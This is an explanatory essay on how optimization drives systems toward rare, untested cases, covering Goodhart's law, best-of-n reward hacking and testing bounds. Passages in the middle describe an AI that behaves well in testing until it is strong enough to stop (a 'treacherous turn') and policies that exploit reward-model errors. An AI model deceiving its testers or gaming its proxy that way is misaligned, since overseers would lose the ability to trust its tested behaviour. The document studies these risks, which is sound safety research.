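# Why optimization drives capable systems toward rare and untested situations

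## What the argument claims and where it came from

Optimization means searching for options that score highly on some measure. Route planners do it, and so do companies that train a chatbot to write answers people rate well. AI safety researchers have argued since at least 2014 that the highest-scoring options are often unusual, so a system that searches hard tends to end up in situations its developers never tested. If they are right, a good record in ordinary use is weaker evidence about a capable system than it seems.

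An everyday example occurred on 19 November 2023, when a dust storm caused long delays on Interstate 15, the usual road from Las Vegas to Los Angeles. Google Maps offered Shelby Easler and her family another way home, which it showed as 50 minutes faster, according to Audacy's *Google Maps takes woman on traumatizing detour through Mojave Desert*. The route led to a closed dirt trail, where Easler's car and those of at least a dozen other drivers got stuck in the sand. Fox Business' *Multiple cars stranded after Google Maps leads them 'straight into the desert'* reported that Google apologized and promised to stop sending drivers down those roads.

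Google's apology gave no cause, so this explanation is a reconstruction. A route planner compares many routes by predicted travel time. On most days it picks the interstate, where its predictions are good because so many people drive it. With the interstate jammed, it picked a road that few cars use, and its prediction for that road was badly wrong. The announced fix covered only those roads. Pujol (2026), in *Google Maps les envoie en plein désert, 5 000 dollars de dégâts*, notes that an Arizona sheriff warned about the app again in summer 2026, though that warning may have had a different cause.

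### The basic terms

The *base distribution* is how often each input, output or state occurs before any optimization. In the desert case, it is how often people drive each road when no app chooses for them. Its *tail* consists of the rare or extreme cases, such as the dirt trail. A *proxy* is a measurable score that stands in for what people want, such as predicted travel time for a good journey home. A *policy* is the rule, often a trained model, that gives the probability of each action or output in each situation. *Optimization pressure* is how strongly a process favors higher-scoring options, and one simple measure is the number of options the process compares. *Distribution shift* is a difference between a system's training or test cases and the cases it later handles.

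Rare inputs, rare outputs and untested states are easily confused, but they are different things. A rare input comes from outside the system, like a storm that blocks the main road. A rare output or action comes from the system, like a route down a desert trail. An untested state is a condition of the world in which nobody has checked how the system behaves. If an app sends ten thousand drivers down the same side street, each request and each route may be common, but the resulting jam may be a state nobody has tested. Rare inputs aren't always untested either, since testers may have tried some of them on purpose.

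Rare outputs can also be harmless. In *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, Soares (2017) describes an experiment in which Bird and Layzell used a simple genetic algorithm (a program that repeatedly varies its best designs so far) to evolve an oscillating circuit. The winning design used the circuit tracks on the motherboard as a radio to pick up an oscillating signal from the test device and play it back, without using the capacitor on the chip. The designers had not imagined this solution, and it did no harm. A new mathematical proof is also a rare output, and people often run searches because they want something rare.

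### The argument in steps

The argument combines mathematics with claims about real systems, often in the same step.

1. Tests sample mostly ordinary cases. This is a claim about practice, and developers can make it less true by hunting for odd cases.
2. Optimization changes which cases occur. It is mathematics that a process which favors higher scores makes high-scoring options more common than they were in the base distribution. That the highest scorers are also rare and strange is a claim about the particular score and the particular options.
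3. The new cases are ones about which the tests say little. It is mathematics that a statistical guarantee for one distribution does not automatically extend to a different one. How much a good test result tells developers anyway depends on how alike the old and new cases are, and on how the system generalizes.
4. So success in ordinary cases may not carry over. "May" is all that follows. To get to harm, one has to add that the proxy and the real goal come apart in the new cases, and that the difference matters.

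A small calculation shows how a chatbot can behave differently in testing and in use. Suppose one in 10,000 of its answers is of some odd kind, and this kind scores higher than everything else. A tester who reads 1,000 ordinary answers has about a 90% chance of never seeing one. A process that draws 10,000 answers from the same chatbot and keeps the top scorer has about a 63% chance of picking one. The result depends mostly on the assumption that the odd kind scores highest, and the calculation gives no evidence for that.

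Optimization pressure can come from the system itself, from training, or from users, and each has a different immediate effect. The system may search over plans or routes before acting, which turns up rare actions. In training, developers adjust the policy toward outputs that score well, which changes how likely every output is. Users may try many prompts and share the ones that work, which gives the system rare inputs.

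### Edge instantiation

Stories about wishes that go wrong are very old. In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), Stuart Russell, a co-author of a standard AI textbook, cites King Midas and the sorcerer's apprentice and restates the point in terms of variables. When a system optimizes a function of *n* variables but the objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often set the remaining variables to extreme values, and people may care about one of those.

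Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who works on aligning AI with human values, made this into a broader hypothesis. In *Edge instantiation*, he defines the term as the tendency for the maximum of most goals we might write down or teach to lie at an edge of the solution space, at what looks to us like a weird extreme. His main example is a response to Bill Hibbard, who had suggested giving AIs the goal of making humans smile, which they could learn from pictures of smiling people. Yudkowsky replied that the real maximum of such a goal would be to fill the reachable universe with tiny molecular smiley faces.

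The example depends on the size of the faces. With a fixed amount of matter *M*, and an amount *m* in each face, the number of faces is *M/m*. The goal specifies only the number, which grows as *m* shrinks, so maximizing it pushes *m* to the smallest value that still counts as a face. Maximization therefore selects an extreme case, which ambiguity alone would not reliably do. If the word "smile" covered many things and the system picked one at random, it would often pick a fairly normal smile.

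Russell's "often" matters because not every variable is pushed to an extreme. The size of a face is pushed there because it trades off against the score, but a variable with no bearing on the score is under no such pressure. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a reply to Russell's statement, grants that the effect is likely when a system maximizes or minimizes some variables and so takes them to values we would not meet naturally. It says the effect is less obvious when the variables need only take plausible values.

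Yudkowsky uses the sorcerer's apprentice to argue that the natural fix, limiting the goal in this way, fails in its simple versions. An agent told to fill a cauldron floods the workplace because its score rises with the amount of water. If the designer forbids it to move more than 50 kilograms, it can build other agents to carry the water. If the score is instead 1 for at least four buckets and 0 otherwise, extra water earns nothing, but an agent that maximizes expected score will still take extra precautions to raise the probability of success from 99.9% to 99.99%. Even an agent that accepts any plan with an expected score above 0.999 is not clearly safe, because flooding the room and pouring four buckets both qualify, and an earlier stage of its processing, perhaps one that minimizes disk space, may rank flooding first.

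These thought experiments do not show how often the scores developers use are highest at such an edge. Yudkowsky says edge instantiation resists simple patches, but he does not call it unsolvable. The possible solutions he lists include an agent whose goals cover everything people care about, one that optimizes only to a limited degree at every stage, and one that avoids large effects on the world.

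Yudkowsky also lists two premises. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that a highly capable agent can have almost any goal, so capability alone does not lead to what the designers meant. The second, the complexity of values, is that what people care about is too complicated for a short formal description. If it were simple, designers could write all of it down, and the most extreme solution would be exactly what they wanted. The argument in steps works with a weaker premise than the second. Even if people's values were simple, a company might still train on a proxy that omits part of them because the proxy is easier to measure.

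### Context change

Edge instantiation concerns where the maximum lies. *Context disaster*, an article on Arbital, the wiki where much of this early work appeared, addresses why nobody would notice the problem in testing. A context change there means a switch from beneficial to harmful operation as an AI gains intelligence or other capability.

In the simplest version the goal stays the same and the options multiply. Let *U* be the score that the AI maximizes and *V* what people really value, with *V* = 0 for the outcome in which nobody runs the AI at all. While the AI is weak it can find and carry out only a narrow set of policies, Π₁. Later it has a wider set, Π₂. The trouble arises when

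*V*(the best policy in Π₁ by *U*) > 0, but *V*(the best policy in Π₂ by *U*) < 0.

A weak AI with the goal of producing smiles can achieve it only by doing its work well and pleasing its users, so every test goes fine. A stronger AI has other options, such as administering heroin, and the same goal now leads it to choose those.

The Arbital article explains the limits of testing with two barrels. Random draws from barrel A support statistical guarantees about the next draw from barrel A, but none about barrel B. They may still tell us something about B if the barrels are alike. The article concedes that simple mathematics does not settle the question, a point that later retellings tend to drop. Electrons before and after 1 January 2017 are also in a sense different barrels, yet nobody doubts the inference from one to the other. Anyone who distrusts a test result therefore needs a substantive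 reason to think the barrels differ, and the wider set of options is meant to be that reason.

The article argues against what the philosopher John Danaher called the "safety test objection", the claim that developers can make sure an AI is friendly by testing it rigorously in a constrained environment before releasing it. Yudkowsky's best-known reply compares the AI to a stranger who has promised you a billion dollars in a deal that a con man could use to steal ten billion. If the stranger gives you five-dollar bills beforehand, that is no reassurance, since an altruist and a con man would both do so. But this reply covers only an AI that deliberately behaves well until it is strong enough to stop, which the article calls a "treacherous turn" and treats separately from the growth in options. Another category, "revving into the red", covers cases where heavy computation sends some part of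 the system down a strange path. The argument about rare and untested situations does not depend on deception. If an AI is not deceiving anyone, the safety test objection keeps some of its force, because good behavior on a narrow set of options is evidence about similar options in a wider one.

### The comparison with computer security

Soares, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), raised the same worry with an audience of engineers at Google in 2017. He said that a program may have a dozen flaws, none of them serious in ordinary use, but an intelligent attacker can find them all and chain them together. Soares did not mean that AI systems will be attackers, and he described the aim of alignment research as preventing that situation from arising. But like an attacker, a system that searches a very large space of options can reach conditions its programmers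 never pictured, because weird edge cases are extremes and objectives often have their optimum at extremes. The researcher Scott Garrabrant summarized this idea in the title of his essay "Optimization Amplifies".

In *AI safety mindset*, Yudkowsky (2017) explains that reasoning about optimizers differs from ordinary engineering in what one has to establish. A bridge builder needs one design that stands up, but a cryptographer needs a design that defeats every attack available to the opponent, and a long run of failed attacks is only probabilistic evidence of that. Similarly, predicting that maximizing some score will produce a certain result means claiming that every other available result scores lower. People can be bad at checking this for their own ideas. Jürgen Schmidhuber, an AI researcher, once proposed that an AI with the goal of compressing its sensory data would do science and make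 art. Both do improve compression relative to doing nothing, but the AI would score much better by setting up a source that encrypts an endless string of zeros and then reveals the key.

By 2019 the comparison had become a way to divide up the whole field. In *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, Pace (2019) contrasts building a system that does what you want with building one that keeps doing so when much stronger optimizers are working on it. Pace's example is Google Search, where (as Pace understands the history) the main changes for a time were meant to stop people from gaming PageRank, the formula that ranked web pages. Pace also quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun as saying that only rather incompetent designers would lack a way to add new terms to an objective after unforeseen bad behavior. Pace thinks this assumes that nothing powerful will exploit the gap first. Fixing a flaw afterwards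 can be good enough if it does harm only by accident, but in a break-in the intruder is already inside by the time anyone notices.

Pace's version requires a stronger assumption than Soares's. It draws on Paul Christiano's suggestion that training may happen to produce policies that score well because they seek influence, which would put a real adversary inside the system. A commenter on *AI safety mindset* had already argued that it was defensible to assume that a maximizer might maximize very well, but much more speculative to assume that any impressive use of gradient descent, the standard training method, might produce a malicious superintelligence. A reply to Pace similarly proposed that developers try to avoid creating powerful adversarial optimization. They would then need very low failure rates but not security in the full sense. Other critics object that the training process is not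 an adversary. The argument in steps doesn't require one, since it also applies to a route planner, but it does require a search strong enough to reach the odd cases.

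## Choosing the highest-scoring option among many

The simplest way to optimize is selection, which means producing some options, scoring each one and keeping the best. Developers of language models do this with *best-of-n* sampling, which draws *n* independent answers from a model, scores each with a proxy and returns the top scorer (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*). The proxy is usually a *reward model*, a second model trained to predict how people would rate an answer. The model that generates the answers stays the same, so *n* alone sets the optimization pressure, and one can calculate how that pressure affects rare cases.

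### Search makes rare things common

Garrabrant's *Optimization Amplifies* starts with random draws from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A single draw exceeds 4 about 0.003% of the time. (Garrabrant's figure of 0.006% also counts draws below −4.) Among a million draws, about 32 will exceed 4, and the chance that none does is less than one in ten trillion. Choosing the largest of the million will therefore almost certainly produce a value that a single random draw would almost never produce.

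Selection can make an outcome more likely only if that outcome is already possible. Garrabrant opens with a puzzle about whether a number with certain digits exists, and a commenter objected that if no such number exists, building a superintelligence won't change that.

The same calculation works for any score. Let *u* be the fraction of a model's ordinary answers that score below a given answer. All *n* draws fall below that point with probability *u*ⁿ, so best-of-n multiplies the likelihood of the answer by

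*n u*ⁿ⁻¹.

An answer's *density ratio* is how many times more likely it is after optimization than under the base distribution. When the highest-scoring of *n* = 64 answers is chosen, the top answer becomes 64 times more likely and the median answer is almost never chosen. About half of the winners come from the top 1% of answers, as *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) points out, while the usual tests of reward models average over all the rest.

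Garrabrant's second example concerns small mistakes in the target. A search draws numbers uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and keeps the one furthest from 0.499. With ten draws, the winner is about equally likely to lie near 0 or near 1, and changing the target to 0.501 makes almost no difference, so a weak search would not reveal that the exact target matters. With a million draws, the winner is almost certainly next to 1 if the target is 0.499 and next to 0 if it is 0.501. This happens because 1 is 0.002 further from 0.499 than 0 is. Ten draws leave gaps of about 0.1 at each end, much larger than that difference, but a million leave gaps of about a millionth.

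### The winner disappoints

Choosing the highest-scoring option favors overestimated options as well as good ones. If a company estimates the value of several projects and funds the one with the highest estimate, it will tend to pick a project it overestimated, even if its estimates are right on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect. In its example, three projects are each worth exactly zero, and each estimate has a standard normal error. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the company should expect the chosen project to fall short of its estimate by that much. With 30 projects, the expected shortfall is about 2, according to a textbook passage by Russell and Norvig reproduced in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

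The curse weakens when the options differ in true value. If the true values of the three projects are one standard deviation apart, the company picks the best project 73% of the time and the expected disappointment falls to 0.54. At three standard deviations apart, the expected disappointment is 0.07. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction, in which they attributed the much lower numbers in their original paper (0.22 instead of 0.54, for example) to an error in their simulation.

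Now let the true values vary too. Give each option a true value *V* and an error *X*, both standard normal and independent, and a score *U* = *V* + *X*. The best of 1,000 standard normal draws averages about 3.24, and the scores are √2 times as spread out, so the best score is about 4.6. Value and error contribute equally to the spread, so on average half of any score is real:

E[*V* | *U* = *u*] = *u*/2.

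The winner is therefore worth about 2.3, half its score. But an average option is worth 0, and even choosing by a perfect score would have yielded one worth only about 3.2. Nothing in this example makes extreme options dangerous, and searching more options still helps: the best of a million has a score of about 6.9 and is worth about 3.4.

Smith and Winkler propose making a Bayesian correction before choosing. It combines each estimate with what is known about typical options and the size of the errors, which pulls high estimates down. In the example above, this halves every score, so the forecast becomes accurate, but the same option still wins. The correction changes the choice only when some estimates are noisier than others. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrated this with ten boxes of gold coins. One is accurately labeled 50. The other nine each hold 45,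 but their labels have large random errors, and the highest reads 60. Someone who trusts that label gets 45 coins instead of 50.

### When the relationship itself changes

Goodhart's law, originally a remark about monetary policy, is the observation that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish several mechanisms behind it in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, two of which require only selection. In the *regressional* form, choosing a high score also means choosing a large error, as in the calculation with 1,000 options. They regard this as unavoidable with any inexact measure. In the *extremal* form, selection reaches a region where the relationship between the proxy and the goal observed in ordinary cases no longer holds.

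The following extremal case involves no random error. Let *x* be a standard normal feature of each option, let the score be *x*, and let the true value be *x* − 0.1*x*³. Across ordinary options, the correlation between score and value is about 0.94, which most people would consider excellent. The best-scoring of ten options typically has an *x* of about 1.5 and a value of about 1.2. The best-scoring of 1,000 typically has a value slightly below zero, and the best-scoring of a million has a value of about −7. The cubic term applies to every option, but only about one in 1,300 has an *x* high enough for it to outweigh the linear term.

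Manheim and Garrabrant call this *model insufficiency*, meaning that a simple relationship fitted to ordinary data was roughly right only in that range. They distinguish it from a *change in regime*, where a different process operates beyond the ordinary region, so even a perfect understanding of that region would not help. For example, wind speed varies with height differently within the atmospheric boundary layer, the lowest part of the atmosphere, than above it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) likens the difference between the regressional and extremal forms to that between interpolation and extrapolation. A Bayesian correction handles the regressional form well if one knows the size of the errors. The extremal form is harder to anticipate because behavior changes sharply, and only as the system scales up.

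### Variables missing from the score

Russell's observation that optimizers often push omitted variables to extremes describes a common way to reach such a region. A small linear program (a problem with a linear score and linear limits) shows how it works. Suppose a coding agent can divide ten hours between writing features, *x*, and checking security, *y*, and only features count:

maximize *x*, subject to *x* + *y* ≤ 10, *x* ≥ 0, *y* ≥ 0.

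The solution is *x* = 10 and *y* = 0. The score doesn't penalize security, but each hour of checking takes an hour that could have raised the score. If security had a separate budget, there would be no trade-off.

Including security in the score doesn't guarantee a balance either. If *x* is hours spent on features and *y* is hours spent on security, maximizing *x* + 0.99*y* still puts all ten hours into features, while maximizing *x* + 1.01*y* puts all ten into security. When the score favors features, requiring *y* to be at least 2 yields exactly 2. To get a mixture from the score itself, the designer needs diminishing returns. For example, √*x* + √*y* gives five hours to each.

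Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version. They assume that people value several attributes of the world, that these draw on a shared limited resource, and that the score rises with some of them and leaves out the rest. If optimization settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. This is because if an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the system could lower it a little, use the freed resource to raise an attribute that is scored, and score higher, so it would not have settled yet.

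Their example is a recommendation system whose designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true value is the sum of these four attributes, whose squares can add up to at most 100. The best mix is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the score counts only revenue and engagement, and the other two can't fall below zero, the highest-scoring mix has about 7.1 of each counted attribute and none of the others, for a total of about 14.1. In their simulation, the total rose at first, leveled off and then fell, and it ended below its starting point whichever two attributes the score included.

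Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add that driving an attribute to its minimum is not necessarily bad. The losses grow without limit only if the ignored attribute can fall far enough and gains elsewhere cannot make up for it indefinitely. A recommendation system that ignores the color of its buttons meets neither condition.

### When more selection gains nothing

In the example with 1,000 options, half of the winning score was real. This result depends on value and error both being normal. If *V* and *X* are both standard normal, a total of 10 most likely consists of about 5 of each, because one draw of 10 is far less likely than two draws of 5. But if the error exceeds *x* with probability 1/*x*³, it exceeds 10 in about one of every thousand options, while the true value exceeds 5 in only about three of every ten million. An option that scores 10 then almost always has an ordinary true value and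 an error near 10.

The second kind of error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of exceeding *x* falls more slowly than any exponential function of *x*. Normal errors are *light-tailed*. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two results about accepting only options whose score exceeds a threshold, as the threshold rises. Both assume that the error is independent of the true value. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the true value's, the average true value of the accepted options returns to that of an option picked at random. If the error's tail is light enough and true values have no upper bound, that average grows without limit.

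When developers train a language model to produce answers that a reward model scores highly, they usually add a safeguard, a penalty on the *KL divergence* between the new model and the original. KL divergence measures how far the new model's output distribution has moved from the original's. It is the logarithm of the ratio of the new model's density to the original's, averaged over the new model's outputs. Developers hope that a model that stays close to the original will stay where the reward model is accurate.

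With a heavy-tailed error, a model can stay very close to the original and still have an enormous average score. Consider the error above, with its tail of 1/*x*³. If the model is changed so that 1% of its outputs have errors above 1,000, its average score rises by about 15, at a KL divergence of about 0.15. If instead 0.001% of its outputs have errors above a million, the average score again rises by about 15, but the KL divergence is only about 0.0003. Going further out in the tail makes any average score possible at as small a divergence as one likes. True quality hardly changes, because nearly all of the outputs are the same as before.

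This proves that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues describe them as one family of high-scoring policies among others, and say that the outcome depends on how training proceeds. Capping the reward rules them out, but it can cause other problems if the true stakes are heavy-tailed, as they are for an agent trading stocks.

Kwa and colleagues tested whether two open reward models, based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B, have heavy-tailed scores. The Pythia model's scores for 30,000 sequences of random text fragments looked roughly normal, as did Starling's scores for 16,000 sequences generated by the chat model Llama 7B. Starling's scores for random sequences were ambiguous. Because sampling rarely reaches the far tail, they also searched directly for high-scoring sequences. These scored only modestly higher and were extremely unlikely under the chat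 model. Producing the best of them 1% of the time would raise the average score by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of about 13.

These results suggest light-tailed errors but don't establish them, because the tests measured scores, not errors. The searches also covered a tiny part of the possible text. The larger problem is the assumption that errors are independent of true value, which Kwa and colleagues say seems to be false in practice. They give a counterexample in which true values are standard normal and errors are light-tailed, averaging zero at every level of quality. Only options with true values between −1 and 1 have any error, so the highest scores all come from mediocre options and strong selection again gains nothing. They think this kind of dependence explains why earlier experiments found that strong optimization reduced quality even though reward models look light-tailed.

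Selecting for a high score can also do harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where extra optimization is useless, from a strong one, where it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, construct a strong case in which errors are heavy-tailed and tend to be largest where the true value is small. Raising the score then drives the true value toward zero, the lowest it can be. The true value falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, so tail heaviness alone does not measure the danger. They also find that when value and error are jointly normal and value varies more than error, the true value keeps rising with the score, whatever the correlation between value and error.

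### When best-of-n rises and then falls

True quality in practice usually has an upper limit, since an answer can't be more than correct. For that case Gui and colleagues work out where best-of-n ends up as *n* grows:

| Error in the score | True value of the winner as *n* grows |
|---|---|
| Normal, independent of true value | Rises toward the best possible |
| Laplace (an exponential tail), independent | Rises to a plateau below the best |
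| Heavy-tailed, independent | Returns to that of a random answer |
| Normal, but largest for poor answers | Can end below that of a random answer |

So if a heavy-tailed score helps at first, the quality of the chosen option must rise and later fall. The last row shows that normal errors can cause the same rise and fall. In one simulation that failed this way, the score still ranked pairs of options correctly about 83% of the time.

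Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat questions with right and wrong answers as a contest between the best-scoring right answer and the best-scoring wrong one. Suppose both sets of scores are normal, right answers score higher on average (μ_c > μ_w), and the scores of wrong answers vary more (σ_w > σ_c). The averages decide the contest when *n* is small and the spreads decide it when *n* is large, so accuracy first rises and eventually falls toward zero. The best wrong answer catches up at roughly

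*n*\* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / 2(σ_w − σ_c)²].

The crossover is very sensitive to the spreads. If the averages differ by 1, *n*\* is about 7 when the standard deviations differ by 0.5, and about 3,000 when they differ by 0.25. Accuracy can start to fall well before the crossover. Suppose, in the second case, that half of all answers are right and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.25. Accuracy then peaks at about 74% with around 30 answers and falls to about 64% by 3,000. A developer who tested this system with at most ten answers per question would see only the improvement.

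Khalaf and colleagues identify four patterns in the true quality of the chosen answer as *n*, the number of answers sampled, grows. Quality may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They call the peak of the third pattern the *hacking threshold*. Their theorem rules out more than one turn for any bounded measure of quality, but this is too broad, as a counterexample shows. Suppose quality is 0 for the lowest-scoring 13% of answers, 1 from there to the 90th percentile, 0.5 up to the 99.9th, and 1.5 above it. The average quality of the chosen answer rises from 0.82 with one sample to 0.89 with two, falls to about 0.55 with forty, and climbs to 1.13 with a thousand. Gui and colleagues prove instead that the best-of-n curve turns no more often than quality itself does as score increases. We should therefore expect a single peak when quality rises with score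 up to some rank and declines beyond it.

Khalaf and colleagues created that situation in an experiment. They took 60,000 answers to a single prompt and made the proxy agree with true quality except among the top scorers, where they reversed the relationship. True quality rose and then fell. In a more realistic test, they trained small reward models on the preferences of another reward model, whose scores they treated as true quality, and corrupted some of the training labels. Some of these proxies produced the same rise and fall, though the researchers hadn't built it in. Stopping at the threshold avoids the decline, as does picking an answer at random, with higher-scoring answers more likely to be picked. Their method for tuning either approach requires a sample of true quality ratings.

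Gui and colleagues looked for the decline in public data covering 65 combinations of task and reward model, with 32 answers per prompt. They found it rarely, and only in code generation. In a separate test on mathematics problems with 256 answers each, none of four reward models showed a statistically clear decline when given both the question and the answer. One of them did on the harder problems when given the answers without the questions. Its accuracy peaked at four answers and was about six percentage points lower at 256.

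So a decline is far from universal at these values of *n*. A decline could still appear at larger values, because best-of-n depends mainly on the top 1/*n* of the ranking. A flaw confined to the top thousandth of answers has little effect until *n* approaches a thousand. Gui and colleagues warn against extrapolating a rising curve beyond the largest *n* tested.

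## What success in ordinary cases still guarantees

Suppose a developer tests a model's ordinary answers, finds almost no failures, and then turns on best-of-n. The developer tested the base distribution, but users now get answers from a different one. The test results still provide some assurance, because best-of-n can only return answers that the model already gives, and it can only make each of them more likely by a limited factor.

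### The density-ratio bound

Let *p*(*y*) be the probability of an output *y* under the base distribution, *π*(*y*) its probability after optimization, and *h*(*y*) the harm it does, which is zero or more. The density ratio of *y* is *π*(*y*)/*p*(*y*). If *M* is the largest density ratio of any output, then

Σ *π*(*y*) *h*(*y*) = Σ [*π*(*y*)/*p*(*y*)] *p*(*y*) *h*(*y*) ≤ *M* Σ *p*(*y*) *h*(*y*).

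The left side is the expected harm after optimization, and the last sum is the expected harm before it. Optimization can therefore multiply expected harm by at most *M*. The factor is exactly *M* if only the outputs with the largest ratio are harmful, so tightening the bound requires more information about which outputs are harmful.

The proof assumes nothing about the proxy, so it holds however wrong the proxy is. It assumes that every output of the optimized system was possible before optimization, since otherwise *M* is infinite. It also assumes that the harm of an output doesn't depend on how often the system chooses it. Directing ten thousand drivers down one side street breaks that assumption, because each route is harmless by itself and the harm comes from the number of drivers sent the same way.

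For best-of-n, *M* is at most *n*, because the earlier formula *n u*ⁿ⁻¹ reaches its maximum of *n* at the top answer, where *u* is 1. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) derives exact probabilities that imply the same limit even when some individual answers are common.

### A one-in-a-million failure

Suppose one in a million of a model's answers is a serious failure, and the proxy scores these failures above every other answer. Best-of-*n* then returns a failure whenever one appears among the *n* draws, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ, or at most *n* × 10⁻⁶. Choosing one answer out of *n* amounts to log₂ *n* *bits of selection*, so each additional bit doubles this bound.

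| Answers compared (*n*) | Bits of selection | Upper bound on failure rate | Actual failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 16.6 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 100% | 63% |

Twenty bits is enough to make a one-in-a-million answer the usual one, and that is less information than three characters of plain text. With ten bits, 99.9% of answers are still fine.

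The worst case is a failure that gets the top score. If the failure scored at the 99th percentile instead, best-of-1,000 would make it about 23 times rarer than in a single sample, because there would nearly always be a higher-scoring sample to choose.

The bound also shows how much testing a developer needs. After reading *m* random answers without finding a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*m*. With best-of-n, the rate is then below 3*n*/*m*, so showing that it is under 1% at *n* = 1,000 takes 300,000 random answers without a failure. Testing the winners is easier. A tester who reads 300 winners and finds no failure can draw the same conclusion, although the model still has to generate 300,000 answers to produce them. The result from testing winners holds only for the same proxy, the same kinds of prompts and the same *n*.

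Systems that select at every step can produce rare outcomes much more often than systems that select once among whole sequences. Suppose a failure requires two consecutive steps, each of which has a base probability of one in a thousand and scores higher than any alternative at that point. Best-of-1,000 applied to whole sequences produces the failure about 0.1% of the time. Best-of-1,000 applied separately at each step produces it about 40% of the time, because each selection can multiply a step's probability by up to 1,000, and two selections can multiply the sequence's probability by up to a million.

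KL divergence is a poor substitute for the largest ratio because it is an average of logarithms. Many papers give the KL divergence of best-of-n as log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, but Beirami and colleagues prove that this is only an upper bound. With two equally likely answers, the true value never exceeds log 2, however large *n* is. A small KL divergence can also accompany a huge ratio, which is a more serious problem for safety. In the earlier heavy-tailed example, the KL divergence was only 0.0003, but the favored outputs had become about ten trillion times more likely.

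### When the proxy is accurate on average

Developers usually know roughly how accurate a reward model is on ordinary answers, but not where its errors are. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, work out what follows from that knowledge. For a given prompt, let *r*\*(*y*) be the true quality of an answer and *r̂*(*y*) the reward model's score, both between 0 and *R*. Their measure of accuracy is the average squared error over ordinary answers:

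ε² = E_*p*[(*r̂*(*y*) − *r*\*(*y*))²].

Next they pick a good policy *π*\* as a standard of comparison and define its *coverage* as

*C* = E_*π*\*[*π*\*(*y*)/*p*(*y*)],

the density ratio averaged over that policy's own outputs. A large *C* means that the base model rarely produces what the good policy produces. If 1% of ordinary answers are good and *π*\* picks evenly among them, each becomes 100 times more likely and *C* = 100.

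Huang and colleagues prove that no method can always do as well as *π*\*. For any method that chooses answers using the base model and the reward model's scores, and any *C* from 16 up to the largest value possible, there is a case in which the method falls short of a policy with coverage at most *C* by at least

¼ √(*C* ε²).

For example, let ε = 0.001 and *C* = 100, with quality between 0 and 1. The reward model could misjudge every good answer by 0.01 and still have an average squared error of only 1% × 0.01² = 10⁻⁶. Someone who sees only the scores can't correct such an error, even with more computation.

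Best-of-n has an additional problem. Leaving out a constant factor, its guaranteed shortfall is

*R C* log(*R*/ε)/*n* + √(*n* ε²),

once *n* is large enough relative to *C*. The term with *n* in the denominator covers the risk that none of the draws is good, and it shrinks as the system draws more. The square-root term covers the risk that the winner has an inflated score, and it grows. It comes from the density ratio again. Since best-of-n can make any answer at most *n* times more likely, it can raise the average squared error from ε² to at most *n*ε².

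The one-in-a-million failure fits this formula. Suppose the reward model is exactly right about every other answer but gives the failure a 1 when it deserves a 0. Then ε² is one in a million and the typical error is 0.001, which would look excellent in any evaluation. At *n* = 1,000, the square-root term is about 0.03. At *n* = 1,000,000, it is 1, the full range of quality, and the system actually fails 63% of the time.

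The best compromise is an *n* that grows in proportion to (*C*/ε)^(2/3), apart from logarithms. The shortfall then shrinks in proportion to ε^(2/3), while the smallest shortfall that any method can guarantee shrinks in proportion to ε. Huang and colleagues show that best-of-n can't do better in general, whatever the *n*, and they give a more cautious algorithm that reaches the limit.

They also identify an exception, which applies when the largest density ratio of *π*\* is modest, and not just the average. The risk of missing a good answer then falls exponentially with *n*, and a well-chosen *n* makes best-of-n nearly optimal. Questions with right and wrong answers fit this exception, because a policy that picks evenly among the right answers has the same ratio for all of them.

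In experiments on grade-school mathematics, the small model Phi-3-Mini generated 8,192 answers per question. Using the weakest of four reward models to select among them lowered accuracy by about 6%, while using the two largest raised it by 12% and 13%. Even very strong selection can therefore improve accuracy when the proxy is good enough, but a developer who knows only the proxy's average error can't tell in advance whether it will.

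Filtering out unsafe answers before selection makes failures rarer, but selecting from more answers can cancel that gain. In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) analyze systems that discard whatever a safety model rejects and return the highest-scoring answer that remains. If the filter catches 99.9% of the one-in-a-million failures, they become one-in-a-billion failures, and best-of-a-million returns one about 0.1% of the time. This gain is equivalent to ten bits of selection. Wachi and colleagues prove that however small the share of unsafe answers that get through, there are cases where the safety and scoring models are both very accurate on average, yet an unsafe answer is almost certain to win after a number of draws proportional to one over that share.

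They also prove a limit for any method that keeps its average density ratio, relative to the answers that pass the filter, at or below some *C*. If unsafe answers make up a share κ of those that pass, their share after selection is at most

κ + √((*C* − 1) κ (1 − κ)).

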